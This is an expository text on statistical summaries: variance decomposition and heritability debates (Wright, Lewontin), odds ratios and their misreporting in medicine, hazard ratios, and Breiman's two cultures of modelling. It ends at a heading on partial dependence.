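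| Source | Degrees of freedom | Sum of squares | Mean square | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between pots | 1 | 14.58 | 14.58 | 16.7 |
| Within pots | 6 | 5.24 | 0.87 | |
| Total | 7 | 19.82 | | |

The source column lists where variation could come from. The overall mean is 3.15, and the two pot means are 4.5 and 1.8. Each plant's difference from the overall mean is its pot mean's difference from the overall mean plus the plant's difference from its pot mean. Squaring each of these three differences and adding up the squares over the plants gives three sums of squares. The last two add up exactly to the first because the plants' differences from their pot mean add up to zero in each pot.

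The degrees of freedom are the number of distances that can vary independently. The eight distances from the overall mean must sum to zero, so any seven of them determine the eighth, which leaves seven degrees of freedom. The distances of the two pot means from the overall mean have one degree of freedom. The distances of the four plants in each pot from their pot mean have three, for a total of six across both pots.

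A mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom. If nitrogen made no difference, both mean squares would estimate the same variance, and their ratio F would usually be near 1. Here a ratio above 6 would arise by chance in about one experiment in twenty, so 16.7 is good evidence of a difference. With two groups, F is the square of the t-statistic from the previous section. Unlike a t-statistic, F can also test for differences among twelve varieties of potato at once.

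The test assumes that plants vary equally in both pots, but these plants don't. Pot 1 contributes 5.00 to the sum of squares within pots and pot 2 only 0.24. The seeds' genetic differences affected height much more when the plants had nitrogen, and the table has no row for that.

Dividing the between-pots sum of squares by the total gives R-squared, the fraction of the variation that a fitted model accounts for, which is 74% here. Researchers report R-squared for regressions of all kinds, and some have proposed a version for circuits in neural networks. F also depends on the number of plants. With 800 plants in the same pattern, F would be about 2,200, but R-squared would still be 74%. Small samples inflate R-squared. Even if nitrogen had no effect, the pots would account for one seventh of the sum of squares on average, because they have one of the seven degrees of freedom.

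Like a standardised coefficient, R-squared depends on how widely the inputs vary. Freedman's two experimenters, who tested the same spring with different ranges of weights, would get R-squared values of 50% and 90%.

### Heredity, environment and chance in guinea pigs

In 1920 the American geneticist Sewall Wright divided the variance in the colour patches on guinea pigs' coats among causes he could not control. Davey Smith (2011) recounts that Wright reasoned from litters. Littermates share their feed, the weather and their mother's health, so any of these that mattered would make littermates alike. Wright found that such conditions had little effect, so most of the variance not due to heredity had to come from irregularities in development, "the intangible sort of causes to which the word chance is applied".

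A later paper by Wright and his student Herman Chase gives these percentages for two stocks:

| Source | Random-bred | Inbred |
|---|---|---|
| Heredity | 40 | 0 |
| Sex | 2 | 3 |
| Mother's age and other factors common to littermates | 6 | 8 |
| Factors not common to littermates | 52 | 89 |

Errors in grading the coats would also end up in the bottom row, so Wright and Chase graded the coats independently. Measurement error turned out to contribute little.

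Genes affect coats in both stocks, but heredity's share is zero in the inbred one because its animals are genetically almost identical and heredity cannot explain their differences. In this case, removing a source of variance left the others much as they were. Without the 40 points for heredity in the random-bred column, the 52 points for chance would be 87% of the remainder, close to the 89% observed in the inbred stock.

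### Dividing any function

A similar division works for any function of independent inputs, including nonlinear ones. Wassily Hoeffding used it in 1948 in a theorem about statistics computed from samples, and in 1993 Ilya Sobol applied it to mathematical models to find which inputs most affect their outputs. The main effect of an input at a given value is the average output with the input fixed at that value, minus the overall average output. The interaction between two inputs is the average output with both fixed, minus the overall average and both main effects. With more inputs, the procedure continues through groups of three, four and so on.

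In the balanced population, the example function f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂ has an average of 2.5 and divides like this:

| x₁ | x₂ | f | Average | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | −2 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −2 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Multiplying any two of the last three columns and averaging gives zero, so their variances add up to the total:

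7.25 = 4 + 2.25 + 1

The shares are 55% for x₁, 31% for x₂ and 14% for the interaction. A main effect's share is the proportion by which learning that input reduces the average squared error of the best guess at the output. For someone who knows neither input, the best guess is 2.5, with an average squared error of 7.25. Learning x₁ reduces that error by 4, or 55%.

Variance shares can also detect effects that a straight line misses. In the earlier example where the outcome was x² and the slope was zero, x has a variance share of 100%.

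The interaction has the smallest share, even though its coefficient, 4, is the largest in the formula. Averaged over x₂, switching x₁ on adds 4 to the output, and half of that comes from the term 4x₁x₂. The main effects absorb most of the interaction term, so a small interaction share does not show that the inputs act separately.

A full decomposition of a function with many inputs has too many terms to be a good summary. For yes/no inputs, it has as many terms as the full table of outputs has rows. Analysts therefore often report two numbers per input, its main-effect share and its total share, which also includes every interaction involving that input. In the example, the total shares are 69% for x₁ and 45% for x₂, which add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. If the inputs are independent, a total share of zero means that the input makes no difference anywhere in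 the population.

### When the inputs are correlated

*Decomposing the Coefficient of Determination in Multiple Regression* describes people's instinct to divide an R-squared among the inputs. When the inputs are correlated, there is no unique way to do this, as Fisher had found with husbands and wives.

The example function has a variance of 10.49 in the correlated population. One way to divide this variance is to enter the inputs one at a time, followed by the interaction, and credit each term with the additional variance it accounts for.

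| | x₁ enters first | x₂ enters first |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 8.41 | 2.56 |
| x₂ | 1.44 | 7.29 |
| Interaction | 0.64 | 0.64 |

When x₁ enters first, it accounts for 80% of the variance. When x₂ enters first, x₁ and the interaction together account for only 31%. Both columns are correct, and each adds up to 10.49. Knowing x₁ helps much less when x₂ is already known. Reporting "x₁ explains 80% of the variance" without giving the order leaves out part of the result. Shapley values avoid choosing an order by averaging over all of them.

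Another approach leaves the overlap as a separate item. The equation fitted to this population was −0.4 + 4x₁ + 3x₂. The variance of 4x₁ is 4, the variance of 3x₂ is 2.25, and the term 2ab, which no longer averages out to zero, contributes 3.6. Adding 0.64 for the interaction gives a total of 10.49. The 3.6 arises because x₁ and x₂ tend to occur together, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

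Wright, in *Statistical Methods in Biology*, ran into this problem with intelligence tests of California children, about 100 living with their own parents and 200 adopted in infancy. He regressed each child's score on the parents' scores and a rating of the home. The standardised coefficient of the home rating was 0.35 for adopted children and −0.13 for children living with their own parents. Wright called the results prediction equations with no biological meaning, because parents' scores are a poor measure of the heredity they pass on.

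Wright drew a diagram with an arrow to the child's score from each supposed cause, including heredity, which nobody had measured. His path coefficients give the strength of each arrow in standard deviations. Among adopted children, the home accounted for 9% of the variance in scores. For children raised by their own parents, his equations give about 7% for the home, 81% for heredity and 12% for the correlation between the two. The 81% depends on his assumption that heredity accounts for everything the home ratings did not measure, and he acknowledged that the data could not separate heredity from unmeasured parts of the environment.

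### Lewontin's objection

Heritability is the share of a trait's variance that is due to genetic differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* distinguishes a broad version, which counts all genetic variance, from a narrow one, which counts only the additive part. Plant and animal breeders were the first to use heritability. Shen and Feldman (2022) recount in *Diversity and its causes* that in 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen inferred from the high heritability of IQ among people of European ancestry that genes largely caused the difference in average scores between black and white Americans.

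Heritability within groups gives no information about the cause of a difference between them, as Lewontin illustrated with two pots of plants. Within each pot, every plant gets the same nutrient solution, so the differences in height are genetic. The difference between the pots comes entirely from nitrogen.

Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) extended the criticism to variance decompositions in general. If two men each lay bricks for a wall, counting the bricks fairly measures their contributions. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks makes no sense. Genes and environments work together in this second way, so nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from each. Geneticists had turned instead to deviations from the population average, which they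 could divide, and in Lewontin's view they had switched to a different question almost without noticing.

He argued that researchers should study the norm of reaction, a graph that plots a trait against an environmental condition such as temperature, with one line for each genotype. In one of his graphs, the lines for two genotypes rise with temperature and cross in the middle, and both genotypes have the same average trait value over the whole range. But if most of the population lives in the cold, one genotype nearly always has the higher value, and an analysis of variance will show a strong genetic effect with very little interaction between genotype and temperature.

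The example function behaves similarly. Suppose x₁ is still 1 in half the cases, but x₂ is 1 in 95% of them, independently of x₁. The shares become 93% for x₁, 5% for x₂ and 2% for the interaction. Setting x₂ to 0 would still cut the effect of x₁ from 6 to 2, but an analyst might conclude from these shares that x₂ hardly matters and that the inputs do not interact. Lewontin rejected the common defence that interactions are usually small, because a study over a narrow range of environments will tend to underestimate them.

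He also argued against the idea that a variance share is the amount by which variance would fall if its source disappeared. In the balanced population, x₂ has a main-effect share of 31%, but fixing x₂ at 1 for everyone raises the variance from 7.25 to 9, while fixing it at 0 lowers the variance to 1. The average of these two variances is 5, which is 2.25 below the original total, as the decomposition implies. The share therefore measures the average reduction from fixing x₂ at values drawn from the population, and can be a badly misleading guide to the effect of fixing it at a particular value.

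Lewontin allowed one exception, when the lines are parallel. Each genotype's advantage is then the same in every environment, and effects estimated in one population hold in others. Even then, the shares of variance do not carry over, since they also depend on how much each input varies. Real lines are often far from parallel. When he plotted the survival of fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, using data from Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky, most of the lines varied with temperature and many crossed. In later experiments on the flies' bristles, he and Anand Gupta also found that strains responded differently to temperature.

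A heritability estimate can also include causes that few people would call genetic. If employers discriminate by skin colour, genes that affect skin colour will affect income, and the resulting income differences will count as heritable.

### The defence, and what a variance share supports

Most philosophers of biology accept Lewontin's conclusion about human traits, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but heritability has defenders. Neven Sesardic, the most forceful of them, argues that philosophers accepted superficially plausible arguments without learning the science. He and his opponents also disagree about whether interactions are large enough to matter, which is partly a question for experiments. Another reply is that Lewontin's alternative, the norm of reaction, can't be measured for humans because nobody can raise the same human genotype in many environments. That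 is a real limitation, but heritability estimates still lack the information a norm of reaction would contain.

Taylor criticises Lewontin for making the causes look easier to separate than they are. In another of Lewontin's thought experiments, two inbred varieties grow in four soils, and Lewontin called the height difference between the varieties genetic. With Taylor's invented heights, the difference is 1, 4, 1 and 0 units in the four soils, so it depends on the soil as well as the genes. Soil accounts for 69% of the variance, variety for 15% and their interaction for 15%. Leaving out the soil with the largest difference reduces the interaction's share to 4%. None of these percentages identifies which genes or nutrients affect height.

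The most persuasive defence of variance decompositions is a more modest one, which *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* illustrates with heart disease. Researchers who know how cholesterol blocks arteries still have to study variation in a population to learn how much of the difference in risk between people comes from cholesterol and how much from exercise.

Twin, family and adoption studies rest on different assumptions but give roughly the same heritability for body mass index, and Davey Smith argues that different biases would be unlikely to produce such similar estimates. Yet obesity has increased within a few decades, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Twins are the same age, so a twin study cannot detect something that makes everyone born later heavier. Heritability can be high among people alive at the same time even when the environment accounts for the whole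 increase between generations.

Breeders can use variance shares without separating causes within an individual. If the parents they select are S units above average, they can expect the offspring to be h²S units above average, where h² is narrow heritability. With a heritability of 0.4, parents 10 units above average would have offspring about 4 units above. This prediction applies to the next generation in similar conditions, so breeders estimate heritability in the population they are breeding. Lewontin accepted this use as legitimate, although he thought it had little practical importance for humans.

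For most other readers, a variance share measures how much better they could predict individual cases in a particular population if they knew an input. This can differ greatly from how much harm the input does. Suppose half of a population smokes, and 10% of smokers die of lung cancer, compared with 1% of non-smokers. If smoking causes the difference, it causes 82% of the deaths. It still accounts for only 4% of the variance in who dies, because most smokers do not get the disease and nobody can tell in advance which ones will.

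Davey Smith reports that smoking accounted for less than 10% of the variance in lung cancer mortality between individuals in a study of male civil servants in London, but more than 90% of the variation in the US lung cancer death rate over time. Chance has a large effect on which smokers fall ill, but that effect largely averages out over millions of people.

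## Odds ratios

Many medical outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a patient develops lung cancer. The risk of such an outcome is the proportion of a group who have it, and the obvious way to compare two groups is the risk ratio, which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. The odds ratio came into general use in medicine because researchers can calculate it from some of the most useful kinds of study, whose data don't reveal the risk in either group. It later became the usual way to report a model of any yes/no outcome, even when the risks were available, and many readers have misunderstood it in those reports.

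### Starting from the patients

To measure the risks directly, researchers would record who smokes and then wait to see who develops lung cancer. In the 1950s, following 100,000 men over 40 for a year would have found only about 50 to 75 new cases. In a case-control study, researchers instead start with people who already have the disease (the cases) and people who do not (the controls), and ask both groups about their past.

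Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, worked this way. They asked twenty London hospitals to notify them of every patient admitted with cancer of the lung, stomach, colon or rectum, and compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of other patients. An exercise key, San José State University's *KEY (Case-Control Studies)*, has their figures for men as a two-by-two table:

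| | Lung cancer | No lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 647 | 622 |
| Non-smokers | 2 | 27 |

In this table, 51% of the smokers have lung cancer, but that percentage doesn't measure the risk of smoking. It is so high because Doll and Hill chose equal numbers of cases and controls. If they had found ten times as many controls with the same smoking habits, the second column would contain 6,220 and 270, and the percentage would drop to 9%. A risk ratio calculated from the table would rise from 7.4 to 12.8.

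The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), where p is its probability. In a table of counts, that is the number of people with the event divided by the number without it. *Odds Ratios*, a guide for readers of the medical journal JAMA, gives the example of patients whose probability of dying is 0.3, so their odds of dying are 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. In Doll and Hill's table, the odds of lung cancer are 647/622 = 1.04 for smokers and 2/27 = 0.074 for non-smokers. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 14.0. With ten times as many controls, both odds would be a tenth as large and their ratio would still be 14.0.

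If a and b are the counts in the top row and c and d those in the bottom row, the odds ratio is ad/(bc). Multiplying a whole column by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the ratio stays the same. A case-control study samples cases and controls separately, so it can estimate the odds of being a smoker among cases (647/2) and among controls (622/27). The ratio of those odds equals the ratio the researchers wanted, which compares the odds of being a case among smokers and non-smokers. Risk ratios lack this symmetry. In data on about 15,000 children from the statistics note *The odds ratio*, hay fever was 3.9 times as common in children with eczema as in the rest, while eczema was 4.4 times as common in children with hay fever as in the rest. The odds ratio is 4.89 in both directions.

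The cancellation works only if the researchers' choice of people within each column does not depend on whether they smoke. If smoking had also put some of Doll and Hill's controls in hospital, the controls would have smoked more than other Londoners and the odds ratio of 14.0 would be too low. Mantel and Haenszel (1959) remark that the right controls for a disease that occurs sporadically are not immediately evident, and that some researchers used people who had died of other causes. The estimate is also imprecise, because only two of the 649 lung cancer patients were non-smokers, and its 95% interval runs from 3.5 to 122.2.

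### When the disease is rare

An odds ratio of 14.0 would be of little use to a doctor who wanted to know about risk, unless the two were connected. If r₁ is the risk among smokers and r₀ the risk among non-smokers, then

odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − r₀) / (1 − r₁)

When both risks are small, the last fraction is close to 1 and the odds ratio is nearly the risk ratio.

Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, pointed this out in 1951. Memorial University's course notes, *Model Based Statistics in Biology*, go through his example, which came from records of American veterans in their forties. Of 35 men with lung cancer, 77% were heavier smokers, compared with 58% of 171 men with other tumours. The odds ratio is (0.77/0.23) / (0.58/0.42) = 2.42.

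Cornfield then took one number from public health records, the rate of lung cancer among all men of that age, which was 155 per million. If 77% of those cases were heavier smokers, they numbered about 119 per million men. Since 58% of men were heavier smokers, their risk was 206 per million. The other 36 cases were among the remaining 42% of men, whose risk was 85 per million. The risk ratio is also 2.42. The outside rate let Cornfield estimate risk in the general population of men that age from a sample in which one man in six had lung cancer. The calculation assumes that the controls smoked as much as other men their age. This is doubtful, according to Memorial University's notes, because the army had issued cigarettes to its soldiers in the First World War.

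Park and Lee (1985), in *A study on the theoretical property and applied range of odds ratio*, trace the formula to Körösy, who used it in 1887 to measure how well smallpox vaccination worked. He gave it no practical interpretation, and it fell out of use for a long time. In 1900, Yule built a coefficient of association from the same ratio, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Cornfield's paper never used the name "odds ratio", but it clearly linked the ratio to a question doctors were already asking, which Körösy had not done. This gave the ratio what Bordt and colleagues call an interpretation, though one that holds only for rare outcomes.

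In *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies* (1956), Cornfield tabulated fourteen case-control studies of smoking and lung cancer. All of them found a higher risk among smokers, but the estimated ratios ranged from 1.2 to 36.4. The study with the highest ratio had only four non-smokers among its 728 lung cancer patients. Cornfield wanted to give a range of plausible values for each ratio instead of only saying whether smoking and cancer were associated, and most of the paper is about how to calculate that range.

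A large ratio does not prove that smoking causes cancer, just as Yule's coefficient did not prove that out-relief caused pauperism. Fisher suggested that some genes might both make people want to smoke and give them cancer. Cornfield and several colleagues replied in 1959 that if smoking were harmless and such a gene explained a ninefold risk ratio, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. No one had found such a gene. The argument uses a ratio of risks because a difference between risks would not have given such a simple bound.

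### The logistic model

A two-by-two table has room for one input. Doctors usually want to take account of several, and a straight line is awkward for a probability because it eventually goes below 0 or above 1. The odds can be any positive number, and their logarithm can be any number at all. The logistic model therefore uses a line for the logarithm of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx

Raising x by 1 adds b to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by exp(b), where exp is the inverse of the natural logarithm. So exp(b) is the odds ratio between two cases whose x differs by 1.

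Hailpern and Visintainer (2003), in *Odds ratios and logistic regression*, fitted this model to records of 1,062 premature babies. The outcome is severe brain damage, and x is 1 if the mother received steroids before birth. Damage occurred in 26 of the 344 babies whose mothers received steroids (7.6%) and 134 of the other 718 (18.7%). The fit gives a = −1.472 and b = −1.032. The odds of damage without steroids are exp(a) = 0.23, and the odds ratio is exp(b) = 0.36, the same as in the two-by-two table. The risk ratio is 0.40.

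The model also works on case-control data, except that the value of a doesn't show how common the disease is outside the study. Suppose researchers include a fraction π₁ of all the people with a disease and a fraction π₂ of all those without it. This multiplies everyone's odds by π₁/π₂, which adds log(π₁/π₂) to a and leaves b unchanged. Hailpern and Visintainer illustrate this with two invented studies that share the same 60 cases but have 40 and 200 controls. Both give b = 1.609, an odds ratio of 5, but a is −0.693 in the first and −2.303 in the second.

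Cornfield applied the logistic model to heart disease. The Framingham Heart Study had followed about five thousand residents of a town in Massachusetts, recording who developed coronary disease. Researchers traditionally studied several risk factors together by sorting people into a table. But seven factors with three levels each make 2,187 cells, or about two people per cell, far too few to estimate a risk. *Jerome Cornfield's Contributions to Epidemiology* (Greenhouse, 1982) describes the logistic function as a way of smoothing such a table. In 1967 Jeanne Truett, Cornfield and William Kannel used it to describe how risk depended on seven factors with eight numbers, one coefficient for each factor and a constant.

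Physicians could put a patient's measurements into the equation to get a probability of heart disease, or use a coefficient to see how the odds changed with one risk factor while the others stayed the same. For example, if the coefficient for blood pressure were 0.02 per unit (an invented figure), a 20-unit increase would multiply the odds by exp(0.4), or about 1.5, regardless of the patient's age or whether they smoked.

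The same odds ratio changes the risk by different amounts for different patients. A patient whose risk would otherwise be 2% goes up to about 3%, and a patient at 30% goes up to 39%. The model therefore has no interaction between blood pressure and age on the log-odds scale, but it has one on the probability scale. An "interaction" in a published logistic regression means that the odds ratio varies, and even without one, the change in risk can differ from person to person. The constant odds ratio is also an assumption of the model, not a finding. Hailpern and Visintainer point out that entering birth weight as a single number forces the odds ratio per 10 grams to be the same for the smallest and largest babies, whatever the data look like.

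### Forty per cent less likely

The logistic model made odds ratios just as easy to produce for common outcomes, where they are no longer close to risk ratios. The best-known case of confusing the two involved *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization* (Schulman, Berlin and colleagues, 1999), which tested whether doctors treat otherwise identical patients differently. The team recruited 720 doctors at two medical conferences. Each watched a recorded interview with an actor who described chest pain, then decided whether to refer the patient for catheterization, in which a specialist threads a thin tube to the heart to look for blocked arteries. The actors wore identical gowns and followed the same scripts. The team varied race, sex, age, type of pain, test results and level of risk (taken from the Framingham data) to create 144 patients.

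The doctors referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women. By coincidence, they also referred 90.6% of the white patients and 84.7% of the black patients. The odds of referral are 0.906/0.094 = 9.6 and 0.847/0.153 = 5.5, so the odds ratio is about 0.6 in both comparisons. The paper's summary gave 0.60 without the percentages.

Reporters covering a study of catheterization referrals took its odds ratio of 0.6 to mean that women were 40% less likely than men to be referred. *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), an article for clinicians, said that women "received 60% of the referrals given to male patients". Given the rate for men, that would imply a rate for women of about 54%, according to a Language Log post quoted in *Science Journalism and How To Present Probabilities*. In July 1999, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch reported in the journal that had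 published the study that the risk ratio was 0.93, meaning women were 7% less likely to be referred.

Reporting one ratio for race was a second mistake, and an accurate risk ratio would not have corrected it. When Schulman and colleagues allowed race and sex to interact, the odds ratios relative to white men were 1.0 for black men, 1.0 for white women and 0.4 for black women. Combined with the overall percentages, these ratios imply that doctors referred about 91% of white men, black men and white women, and 79% of black women. The 0.6 for race averages no difference for black men with a larger difference for black women. The evidence for the interaction was borderline (p = 0.06), and only two actresses played all the black women, so the doctors may also have been responding to their performances.

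By then, according to California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, the White House had held meetings and there was talk of congressional hearings. The researchers conceded that odds ratios had probably caused confusion. The journal's editors accepted responsibility and wrote that "the evidence of racism and sexism in this study was overstated". The president of the Association of Black Cardiologists objected that the disparity mattered however anyone reported it. He had a point, because a gap of 12 percentage points between patients with identical symptoms is substantial, though it is much smaller than the gap most people had read about.

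Specialists also mistake odds ratios for risk ratios in their own papers. *An Odd Measure of Risk* (Holcomb, Chaiworapongsa and colleagues, 2001) examined 151 articles with odds ratios from two leading obstetrics journals and found that 39 (26%) described an odds ratio as if it were a risk ratio. One article reported an odds ratio of 24.0 and concluded that a woman's risk of a difficult labour rises more than twentyfold if her twin sister had one. That is impossible, because 11% of women whose twins had no difficulty had a difficult labour themselves, and twenty times that risk would be 220%.

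When the risk r₀ in the comparison group is available, a reader can convert an odds ratio with a formula that Holcomb and colleagues used:

risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − r₀ + r₀ × odds ratio)

The formula gives about 6.8 for the twins. It is exact for a simple two-by-two table and approximate for an odds ratio that accounts for other inputs. As a rule of thumb, an odds ratio between 1 and 5 exceeds the risk ratio by less than 20% when r₀ is at most 5%.

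Two decades later, *Effect size reporting among prominent health journals* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) sampled 400 articles from four journals. Most gave odds ratios without putting the size of the effect into words. Of the 94 that did, 54 got it wrong. One said that households that had received information about chickens were "8.3 times more likely" to know about a vaccine. Since 78% of the other households knew about it, the risk ratio was 1.24.

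The count of 54 overstates the problem, because Chu and colleagues marked "50% more likely" as wrong for an odds ratio of 1.5 even when the outcome was rare and the odds ratio nearly equaled the risk ratio. In the obstetrics survey, 30 of the 39 misdescribed results could be checked, and in half of those the odds ratio differed from the risk ratio by more than 20%.

### An average that is not an average

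Converting to risks deals with that mistake. Another property of the odds ratio is harder to notice and affects even readers who understand odds. Suppose a treatment helps people recover, and a population has equal numbers of severe and mild cases. Half of each group, chosen at random, receive the treatment.

| | Recovery, untreated | Recovery, treated | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
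| Severe cases | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| Mild cases | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| Everyone | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.86 | 3.45 |

The treatment quadruples the odds in both severity groups, from 0.25 to 1 and from 1 to 4, but multiplies them by only 3.45 in the whole population. The results differ because averaging the odds is not the same as converting the average probability to odds. The untreated odds average (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625, but the average untreated probability, 0.35, corresponds to odds of 0.54. Severity is not a confounder, meaning a factor that distorts the comparison because it differs between treated and untreated people, since severe cases make up half of both the treated and the untreated.

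Statisticians call a measure collapsible if, in the absence of confounding, its overall value is a weighted average of its values in the groups. The risk difference and the risk ratio are collapsible, but the odds ratio is not. The gap between the overall odds ratio and the group odds ratios grows as the groups become more different. *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios* (Cummings, 2009) gives an example in which the untreated risks are 0.2 and 0.8, and the odds ratio is 4.00 in each group but 2.58 overall.

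In the linear models that Yule studied, adding an input that is uncorrelated with x₁ leaves the coefficient of x₁ unchanged. This is not true of logistic models. In a logistic model of the table above, the coefficient for treatment is log(3.45) = 1.24 without severity and log(4) = 1.39 with it, although treatment and severity are uncorrelated. Researchers often take a change like this as a sign that they have removed confounding, but here there was none. Two studies of the same treatment can also report different odds ratios just because one team measured severity and the other did not. Both results are correct, since 4.00 is the odds ratio among people of the same severity and 3.45 is the odds ratio between the whole treated and untreated populations.

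The same property can make the odds ratio a poor approximation of the risk ratio even when the outcome is rare overall. In another of Cummings's invented examples, seat belts halve the risk of death in crashes at any speed. Only about 4% of the people in crashes die, so the unadjusted odds ratio is 0.49, close to the risk ratio of 0.50. But most of the deaths occur in high-speed crashes, where half of the people without belts die. A logistic model that includes speed gives an odds ratio of 0.36, which would be wrong to report as a 64% reduction in risk because the true reduction is 50%.

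### Whether to keep it

Odds ratios are largely uncontroversial in case-control studies, since they are what the data can provide. They are disputed in trials and surveys where researchers know the risks but report odds ratios by default because logistic regression produces them.

Defenders of the odds ratio make two mathematical arguments. The first is that it treats an outcome and its opposite symmetrically. If 25% of patients die on a drug and 50% on a placebo, the odds ratio is 1/3 for death and 3 for survival, which are reciprocals. The risk ratio is 0.5 for death but 1.5 for survival, so an author could make the drug sound more or less impressive by choosing which to report. The second is that a risk ratio cannot be constant across a varied population, since a risk of 0.6, for example, cannot double. Odds can always double, so a constant odds ratio is at least possible, and a model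 built on it never predicts a probability above 1.

Cummings is not persuaded by the second argument. Swapping the groups turns a risk ratio above 1 into one below 1, which can apply to any risk. More importantly, a summary can be useful without being constant if it is an average of something. The risk ratio of 1.86 in the table is the average risk with treatment divided by the average risk without it, which is what a health service would want to know. The overall odds ratio of 3.45 has no similar interpretation, since it is neither the average of the two groups' odds ratios nor the ratio of their average odds, both of which are 4.

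On balance, the arguments for the odds ratio strongly support fitting a logistic model but only weakly support reporting its coefficients as the result. Researchers can use the fitted model to calculate each person's probability of the outcome with and without the treatment, then report those risks or their average difference, known as an average marginal effect. Reporting practice is changing slowly and unevenly. Chu and colleagues found that the share of articles mentioning odds ratios fell during the 2010s in JAMA and the American Journal of Public Health, stayed level in the New England Journal of Medicine, and rose in PLOS One.

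### Hazard ratios

Many trials record when patients die as well as whether they do. The hazard is the rate of death at a given moment among the people still alive. In 1972 the British statistician David Cox proposed a model in which each input multiplies the hazard by a fixed amount:

hazard at time t = h₀(t) × exp(bx)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard when x is 0, and it can vary over time in any way. Cox found a way to estimate b without knowing h₀(t), using only which patient died at each time of death and who else was still at risk. The hazard ratio is exp(b), and medical journals now report it as routinely as the odds ratio.

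The hazard ratio has a similar defect, which gets worse with time. Suppose that half the patients in a trial are frail, with a hazard of 1 death per person per year, and half are robust, with a hazard of 0.1. A drug halves both hazards. At the start, the hazard ratio in the whole trial is 0.5. Two years later, most of the frail patients without the drug have died, and only 14% of the survivors in that group are frail. The drug has kept more of its frail patients alive, so they make up 29% of its survivors. The hazard ratio between the two groups is then 0.79. The drug still halves the death rate of everyone who takes it, but a reader could conclude that it is wearing off. Even with perfect randomisation, a single hazard ratio for the trial depends on how long the researchers followed the patients. The proportion of each group alive after two years, 64% with the drug and 48% without, does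 not have this problem.

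## Partial dependence and other summaries computed from predictions

Statisticians can calculate the average marginal effect and the proportion of patients alive after two years from a model's predictions, without interpreting its coefficients. This is a convenience with logistic and Cox models, whose coefficients can also be interpreted directly. By the 1990s, statisticians were also fitting models with many parameters that had no separate meaning. They summarised these models by running them on chosen inputs and averaging the predictions.

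### Two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman argued that his profession had neglected such models. He divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the first, which he estimated at 98% of statisticians, assume that data come from a formula plus noise, such as a linear or logistic model, and draw conclusions from the fitted parameters. Those in the second treat the process that produces the data as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts new cases well.

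His main objection to the first culture was that conclusions drawn from a fitted formula describe the formula rather than nature. If the formula approximates nature poorly, the conclusions may be wrong, and the usual tests of fit often miss the problem. In a simulation with seven inputs, the tests did not reject a linear model until the true relation was extremely nonlinear.

Breiman preferred random forests. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 50, and gives a prediction at the end of each branch. A forest combines many trees, each grown with some randomness, and predicts the most common answer among them. In a test on letter recognition, a single tree misidentified 12.4% of the letters and a forest 3.4%. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F. His friends in biostatistics told him that doctors "can interpret logistic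 regression" and would choose it over a black box of fifty trees.

Breiman replied that the goal was accurate information, which people could extract from a complicated model after fitting it. His example was 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone survives is wrong for 20.6% of them. Logistic regression with all 19 inputs was wrong for 17.4%, and a random forest for 12.3%. He concluded that logistic regression had learned too little for people to put much trust in its coefficients. The argument is reasonable, though the difference between the two methods is about eight patients.

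However, accuracy is not enough to determine which explanation is right. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, starting from different random weights, and got 32 distinct solutions. They had about the same error on new cases, but each gave a different picture of the data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A summary of one accurate model may therefore describe only one of many models that fit the data about equally well.

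### One curve per input

There was already a compromise between the two cultures. In 1986 Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani published the generalized additive model, which replaces each coefficient with a curve:

prediction = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

For a yes/no outcome, the sum of the curves gives the log odds. The fitting procedure typically adjusts one curve at a time to fit what the others leave unexplained, and repeats this until the curves stop changing. A reader can then look up how much a given age or blood pressure adds to the prediction, which is the same for every patient with that value.

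Each input's curve is the same for everyone because an additive model has no interactions. When the inputs are yes/no, each curve has only two points, so the additive model is linear. In the correlated population, the best additive fit to the example function f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂ is the equation −0.4 + 4x₁ + 3x₂ from the section on regression. It predicts 3.6 for (1,0), where the true output is 2.

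How much interactions between inputs matter depends on the data. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced gradient boosting, which adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. If each tree splits the data only once, the sum is an additive model, with one curve per input. The paper compares such models with ones built from larger trees, which can include interactions. For the incomes of 9,409 shopping-mall customers, the additive model's average error was 60% of the error from always guessing the same income, and trees with 21 leaves reduced that only to 59%. For the titanium content of 13,317 garnets, where interactions mattered more, larger trees reduced the error from 58% to 46%.

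### How partial dependence works

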